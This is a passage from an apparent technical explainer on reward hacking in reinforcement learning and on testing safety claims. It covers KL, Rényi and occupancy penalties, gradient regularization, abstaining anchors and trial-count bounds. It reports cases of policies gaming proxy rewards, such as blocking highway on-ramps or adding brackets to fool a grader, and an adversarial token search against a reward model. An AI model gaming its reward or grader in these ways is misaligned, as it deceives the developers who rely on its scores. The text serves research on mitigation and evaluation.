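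For example, suppose the error is unrelated to usefulness and exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1. Suppose also that a policy picks answers with errors above some threshold a small fraction of the time. The last column shows the most any policy with the same divergence could gain if the errors were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Error sought | How often | KL divergence | Average reward gained | Limit with normal errors |
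|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | 1% | 0.22 nats | 150 | 0.66 |
| Above 1 million | 0.1% | 0.034 nats | 1,500 | 0.26 |
| Above 100 million | 0.01% | 0.0045 nats | 15,000 | 0.09 |

As the divergence shrinks, the reward grows but average usefulness does not change. A developer who saw a high reward and a tiny divergence would have good reason to be pleased.

With light-tailed errors, a small divergence allows only a small gain in reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if such errors are also independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then average usefulness grows without limit as the penalty weakens. This result can fail without independence. Suppose usefulness is normally distributed and the scoring program makes errors only on mediocre answers, but those errors vary more than usefulness does. Nearly all the answers with the very highest scores are then mediocre.

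Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the scores from a model based on Pythia 1.4B looked approximately normal. Starling 7B-alpha's scores also looked light-tailed on 16,000 texts written by a chat model, but were ambiguous on random tokens. The researchers then searched directly for token sequences that Starling would score too highly. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have required a divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

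The search therefore found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart in these reward models, but it covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Kwa and colleagues also point out that a heavy tail doesn't guarantee that training ends in disaster, because the policies in their proof are only some of those with high reward. They think failure is more likely when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust the penalty to reach a target divergence. In their view, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured may come from errors that depend on usefulness, which can do damage even with light tails.

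Developers can prevent the unlimited growth by bounding the reward, but the agent then ignores differences beyond the bound. A trading program with clipped rewards, for instance, receives the same penalty for a ruinous loss as for a large one if both exceed the bound.

### Penalizing the situations a policy reaches

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) keeps a reference policy but penalizes divergence from its occupancy measure, which is the distribution of situations and actions that a policy produces as it runs, with later steps counting less. In one of the paper's simulations, a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy reward favors spending less on insulin. A policy can give slightly less than the reference at every dose and look similar at each step, while the small differences add up and the patients' glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

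Their theorem applies to a proxy that has a correlation of r with the true reward in the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. With gains measured in standard deviations under the reference,

true gain ≥ (1/r)·[proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5, but a proxy gain of 0.6 guarantees only that the true reward doesn't fall. The developer has to know the correlation, and the guarantee covers average reward, not the rate of a particular bad event.

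Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in several simulations. Higher true reward is better, and each figure is the median of five runs.

| Simulation | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
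| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the traffic policy raised average speed by blocking highway on-ramps, which left cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The penalty on situations helped most in the glucose task, where the penalty on actions gave no improvement over the reference policy.

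The method takes more computation because nobody can calculate the occupancy divergence directly. A second neural network has to estimate it by learning to distinguish the two policies' behavior. The table also reports each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer normally can't see the true reward, so choosing the strength may be hard or even impossible. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested occupancy penalties on tasks where the best policy is far from the reference. Often, any penalty strong enough to stop the hacking also kept the policy from improving much.

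For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalizing divergence in situations is the same as penalizing divergence in actions, so only the type of divergence matters. In this setting, chi-squared did slightly better than KL, with a true reward of 16.94 against 16.81. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference between situations and actions to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

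### Penalizing large probability ratios

The Rényi divergences of order above 1 give more weight than KL to answers whose probability has risen enormously. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that gained 15,000 points has a KL divergence of 0.0045 nats from the reference but an order-2 Rényi divergence of 36.8 nats, so even a generous limit on the Rényi divergence would exclude it.

Zhang and colleagues, who also bound the Rényi divergence of best-of-n sampling, derive the best policy under such a limit. With α for the order and t for a threshold that depends on the budget, it is

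π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·(r(y) − t)^(1/(α−1)) for answers with r(y) above t

and zero for the rest. At order 2, an answer's weight grows in proportion to its reward above the threshold instead of exponentially. They prove that a fixed budget then limits the average reward even for heavy-tailed errors, provided the tail falls at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ.

They tested the idea by raising the size of a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which kept the ranking of answers but made extreme scores far more extreme. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger evaluator rose and then collapsed as training continued. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and then leveled off.

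In another experiment, a small model learned to attack a reward model with token sequences that did not have to make sense as text. Heavy tails appeared without any artificial transformation, and the Rényi penalties again kept the evaluator's score from falling. This complicates the reassuring measurements by Kwa and colleagues, because a reward model can look light-tailed on ordinary text and still have extreme errors that an optimizer finds.

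The comparison isn't entirely fair to KL because the researchers used the same penalty strength for every order. Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so higher orders also meant a stronger penalty overall. The divergence also restricts good rare answers as much as bad ones. At order 2, a budget of 1 nat limits an answer with a reference probability of one in a million to a probability of 0.13%, even if it is the best answer available.

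### Steering away from sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, remove the reference from the objective. They assume that similar answers deserve similar rewards. If a tiny change, such as an extra bracket, makes the score jump, the jump is probably an error in the proxy. Their method therefore looks for flat regions, where small changes to the policy barely affect its reward. Training maximizes

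average proxy reward − γ·‖∇J‖²

where ∇J is the gradient of the average proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the regularization. The researchers compared this method with a KL penalty on several tasks.

| Task | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, 3-billion-parameter model (win rate) | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| School mathematics, 1.5 billion, checked by a rule (accuracy) | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
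| School mathematics, 1.5 billion, graded by a language model (accuracy) | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The model in the last row started at 37.5%, so training without regularization nearly destroyed its ability to solve the problems. In a similar run with a smaller model, the policy learned to exploit the grader by adding unnecessary brackets and formatting tags.

Ackermann and colleagues offer another explanation for why resetting the reference helps. In theory, resets only weaken the penalty, but in their summarization experiments no fixed penalty strength worked as well as resetting. They found that long training between resets led to flatter regions, where the reward model was more accurate.

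Gradient regularization takes little extra computing. In one setup, it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. But it sets no limit on divergence, so a developer making a safety argument can't apply the bounds on p without measuring the final policy separately. The theory also assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens. The method could encourage hacking if the proxy is wrong over a wide, flat region. The researchers didn't observe this, but they advise checking for it in new settings.

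### An anchor that abstains when unsure

Cohen and colleagues prefer to change the reference. They would replace the ordinary imitator with the one that asks for help, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models assigns. If the true model of the demonstrator is among them, this probability is never higher than the demonstrator's own, and so

KL(policy ‖ anchor) ≥ KL(policy ‖ demonstrator)

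Any limit on divergence from the anchor then also limits divergence from the demonstrator, a guarantee that an ordinary imitator can't provide. If the demonstrator never takes an action, the anchor gives that action zero probability, so the policy can't take it under any finite divergence limit.

The drawback is that the agent can't always act. In the yellow-light example, the imitator asks for help 10% of the time. A policy that never asks diverges from the imitator by at least −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, at each such decision, so it uses up a budget of 10 nats by the 95th. The agent therefore has to be allowed to abstain, and a person has to be able to take over.

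Nobody has built such an anchor for a large language model, because the exact method requires far too much computation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate it. They are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every important possibility.

A strict anchor may also forbid good behavior. In the discussion under a forum post by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, one commenter replied that learning from rewards has limits too, and that where people can predict what deserves a reward, they can probably also predict what normal behavior would look like. Another disagreed, because people can often recognize a good result without recognizing the steps toward it. They might reward a program for winning at chess or curing malaria even if they would never have taken some of the steps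 themselves.

A calculation supports the objection. Suppose winning a chess game takes 40 moves, each of which the demonstrator would play once in 1,000 times. Each move adds 6.9 nats of KL divergence, for a total of 276, whereas 20 nats were enough for the silent teacher. A KL limit high enough to allow the chess would also allow a lot of simpler bad behavior. With the abstaining anchor, the agent would often have to hand such a move to the demonstrator, who would probably play something more ordinary. Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation and expect their approach to perform somewhat above human level without catastrophe, but not as well as possible.

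## Tests to pass before the safety claim is accepted

Every failure described so far can occur even when the divergence is small, so a safety claim needs other evidence. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort, asking first where the log came from, then running tests on the log, and then running trials of the policy. Before any of these, the developer should write down the bad event and the highest rate of it that anyone would accept. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that route tasks among AI agents, recommends setting such criteria before testing and reporting results separately for each kind of work, because an average can hide the harm a policy does on one kind.

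### Where the log came from

These questions are for the people who collected the log, because the log can't reveal what is missing from it.

| Question | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| What did anyone delete or cut short? | The number of episodes that began matches an independent count, and every missing ending has a known reason | The log has no failures, and nobody knows how many episodes began |
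| Who could step in? | Every takeover has a flag, a proposed action and an executed action | An operator was present, but the log has no flags |
| What could the demonstrator perceive? | Every cue that demonstrators used is in the log or has no bearing on the outcome | Demonstrators mention a cue, such as a horn, that no sensor recorded |
| Which cases went elsewhere? | The log covers the same mix of cases that the policy will face | A dispatcher sent the hard cases to someone else |

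The last question comes from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which warns that a log can be artificially easy because the previous policy sent hard work elsewhere. The assessment can continue after a failure on deletions or takeovers if the developer knows how many outcomes are missing, because worst-case bounds still give a usable q.

The hardest test to pass is whether the log contains everything the demonstrators perceived and acted on. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* points out that learning a policy from hospital records assumes no unmeasured confounding, which is rarely true, since clinicians also act on impressions they never write down. One way to find missing cues is to show demonstrators only what the log contains and ask them to choose again. Drivers at the blind junction would say they can't tell from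 the log whether to brake.

### Training on wrong rewards

The experiments in which Li and colleagues trained policies on wrong rewards also provide a test of how much good behavior comes from the log's coverage alone:

1. Make three copies of the log. Replace the rewards with zeros in one and with random numbers in another, and reverse their sign in the third.
2. Train a policy on each copy, run it, and measure how well it does on the true reward.
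3. Compare the worst of the three results, J_min, with an estimate J* of the best possible result:

score = J* / max(J* − J_min, 0)

If the best possible result is 100, the score is 5 when the worst policy gets 80 and 1 when it gets 0. The score is infinite when the worst policy matches the best possible result, as it did for two logs of expert behavior by simulated robots. The score depends on where the scale starts, so adding 100 points to every result would change the score of 5 to 10.

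For a safety claim, it is more useful to count how often each of the three policies causes the bad event. If they all avoid it, the log's coverage probably gives some protection against a badly chosen reward. If one of them often causes it, staying within the support isn't enough, and the developer needs separate evidence that the reward is sound. The developer should use the same algorithm as for the real policy, since a less pessimistic one can give a very different result.

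Passing this test doesn't prove that the real reward is harmless. For example, the real reward might favor speed at the busy junction, where the log has had its failures deleted. A pessimistic learner trained with zero rewards would wait for a wide gap, because the log has more entries for waiting. It would also wait if trained with the reversed reward, and usually with random ones. All three policies would then fail about 1% of the time, while the policy trained on the real reward would squeeze through and fail 50% of the time. The test also requires a simulator or real trials, because scoring the policies on the filtered log would hide the failures again.

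*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning with random rewards raised the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. A developer who saw only the 29.1-point gain would overestimate how much of it came from rewarding correct answers.

The cause of such gains is disputed. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes them to test answers the model had memorized. But Mao, Yu and colleagues (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026) also saw gains on newly generated problems. They trained two versions of one model on identical answers with identical random rewards. The version from the end of pretraining gained 2.9 points on average. The other came from early in mid-training, the next stage, which uses more task-focused data, and it gained 13.7. Individual runs varied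 widely, so a single run isn't a reliable test. All three papers measured accuracy, and a developer testing for safety would have to count bad events instead.

### Comparing an imitator with the recorded probabilities

Another test looks for hidden influences on the logged actions. It works only if the log contains the probability with which the system chose each action, which a machine can store but a person can't supply. Ma, Wang and Narayanaswamy (2019), in *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning*, train a policy π to imitate the log and then calculate

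loss = (1/n) · Σ ln[ μᵢ / π(aᵢ|xᵢ) ]

where xᵢ is the recorded situation in entry i, aᵢ is the action, and μᵢ is its recorded probability. The loss estimates the KL divergence of the logging system from its imitator. It approaches zero if the imitator has the same information as the system and a flexible enough model. A loss clearly above zero means that the system used something missing from the log, or that the imitator's model is too simple.

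Ma and colleagues illustrate this with records of kidney-stone treatment, in which 24% of patients with small stones and 77% of those with large ones had open surgery. If the log omits stone size, the best imitator chooses surgery half the time, whatever the stone's size. Its loss is 0.14, compared with zero for a perfect fit. Leaving out size also makes surgery look less effective than the alternative (78% of patients cured against 83%), even though surgery cured a higher share of patients in both size groups.

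Training a larger imitator helps to show whether the loss is high because the imitator is too simple or because the log is missing variables that influenced the decisions. In a simulation based on images of digits, a larger model reduced the loss from 0.60 to 0.02, so the smaller model had been too simple. On a log of online advertisements, a more complex model reduced the loss only from 0.40 to 0.35, and the log's publishers confirmed that the log was missing some of these variables.

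A loss clearly below zero is also a warning, because it means the recorded probabilities didn't produce the logged actions. Suppose the delivery cart proposes to go with probability 0.3 at every crossing, and the log pairs that probability with whatever the cart did after unflagged takeovers. The loss is then about −0.008, and 10,000 entries are enough to distinguish that from zero.

The test is weak for rare cues. If a driving program with a microphone produced the log, and a horn sounded at one junction in 1,000, the loss would be only 0.008, yet a clone without a microphone would collide at almost one junction in 1,000. The test can also raise a false alarm over a harmless influence, such as a passenger who chooses the lane. Estimating missing probabilities from the log doesn't help, because the estimate leaves out the same cues and the imitator will match it.

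For logs without probabilities, *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) offers a test for hidden confounders that compares several environments, such as different hospitals. The test assumes that the causes of actions and the causes of outcomes change independently across environments. If they appear to change together, a hidden confounder may be responsible.

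### Trials without the safeguard

The policy should first run alone in simulation, where its own actions lead to the next situation and compounding errors can appear without hurting anyone. The survey of robot learning by Gao and colleagues cites an experiment in which error on recorded actions predicted success on a real robot poorly (correlation 0.31), while success in a closely matched simulator predicted it much better (0.92). Developers can also search for disturbances that make the policy fail. According to *AI Sandboxes* (2026), connecting real hardware to the simulated world also exposes timing faults.

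A simulator contains only the dangers that somebody built into it. If no simulated car ever comes around a blind corner, the cloned policy that can't hear horns will pass the test.

The next test is shadow mode, in which the policy receives live inputs and records what it would do while a person or an older system stays in control. This reveals missing inputs, delays and dangerous proposed actions. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that, in experiments with upgrades for embodied agents such as robots, isolated tests found 48 problems per run and shadow mode found another 25. Eight of the 25 involved unstable retries, which the isolated tests had missed entirely.

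Shadow mode can't show what would have happened if the policy's proposed action had been taken. If the policy proposes to go and the human driver waits, someone has to judge whether going would have caused a collision. The driver's actions also determine every new situation, so the policy's errors never compound. Hospitals call such tests silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports huge variation in how hospitals run them, so a claim that a system passed one means little without details of how the trial was run.

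Finally, the policy performs a few low-risk tasks in the real world, with hard limits and a fallback. An operator can stay for this stage if the developer counts every takeover as a failure. A crossing with neither a takeover nor a collision would normally have ended the same way without an operator, so this count gives a cautious estimate of how often the policy would fail unaided. The estimate is wrong if other road users behave differently because they can see an operator.

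Limited use doesn't test the policy in the places and conditions it excludes, or reveal long-term reactions to the policy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a live policy can change which cases arrive later. For example, drivers might learn that the cart always yields and stop slowing down for it.

### How many clean trials are enough

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1−p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

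p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A policy has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A policy that fails once in 10,000 trials on average has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure. If it fails once in 100,000, the chance is 74%. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 47,000 trials. If the developer retrains the policy after a failure, the count restarts from zero.

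The trials must also be independent and resemble the intended use. An episode of 1,000 steps counts as one trial. Suppose the danger depends on a junction's layout, and all 30,000 crossings take place at ten junctions chosen at random. Even if none of the ten is dangerous, up to 26% of all junctions could still be dangerous. If only 300 of the crossings are at night, the bound for night driving is 1%.

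The bound also assumes that observers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a report that none occurred. If observers miss half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. This matters especially for language models, because an automated checker may miss harmful answers that resemble ordinary ones.

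### Writing the claim down

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) shows how to document such evidence. It examines the AI Clinician, a program that learned from hospital records to recommend fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. For each of four hazards, the paper defines the hazard and lists how often it occurs in the records, the evidence and the remaining doubts. One hazard is leaving low blood pressure largely untreated, and one doubt is that doctors have no agreed threshold for low pressure.

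After the researchers added penalties for hazardous decisions to the reward, the program recommended such decisions in 1.9% of recorded situations, while the clinicians made them in 2.2%. Departing from the log seems to have made the decisions slightly safer. But the clinicians may have had reasons that the records omit, and the comparison doesn't show what would have happened to patients if the program's recommendations had been followed.

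A claim for the delivery cart might read as follows, with invented details:

> Version 12 of the policy, running without an operator, collides at fewer than 1 in 10,000 crossings, with 95% confidence. This applies on dry days at junctions on the current delivery map. In 30,000 trial crossings, each at a junction picked at random from that map, the cart had no collisions and the operator never took over. The training log includes every crossing the cart began and flags every takeover, but it has no sound. We have not tested the policy at night or in rain.

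The claim should also list the changes that void it.

| Change | Why the old evidence no longer applies | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The company removes the operator | If the trials counted only collisions, the operator's rescues improved the result | Recount takeovers as failures, or run new trials |
| The developer retrains the policy or changes its reward | The trials tested a different policy | Run new trials, or bound the change from the tested version |
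| The developer resets the reference | The reported divergence no longer covers the whole distance from the original | Measure the final policy against the original reference |
| Someone filters the log or adds to it before retraining | The log's coverage has changed | Repeat the questions and tests on the log, then test the new policy |
| The cart gets new sensors, routes, hours or speeds | The trials didn't include these conditions | Run trials in the new conditions |

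Even a small update can greatly weaken a safety guarantee based on testing. Suppose trials have shown that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 episodes, and retraining then gives it a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the tested version over a whole episode. The KL bound allows a failure rate of 0.38%, or 38 times the tested limit. If the developer can instead show that no episode became more than twice as likely, the limit only doubles, to 1 in 5,000.
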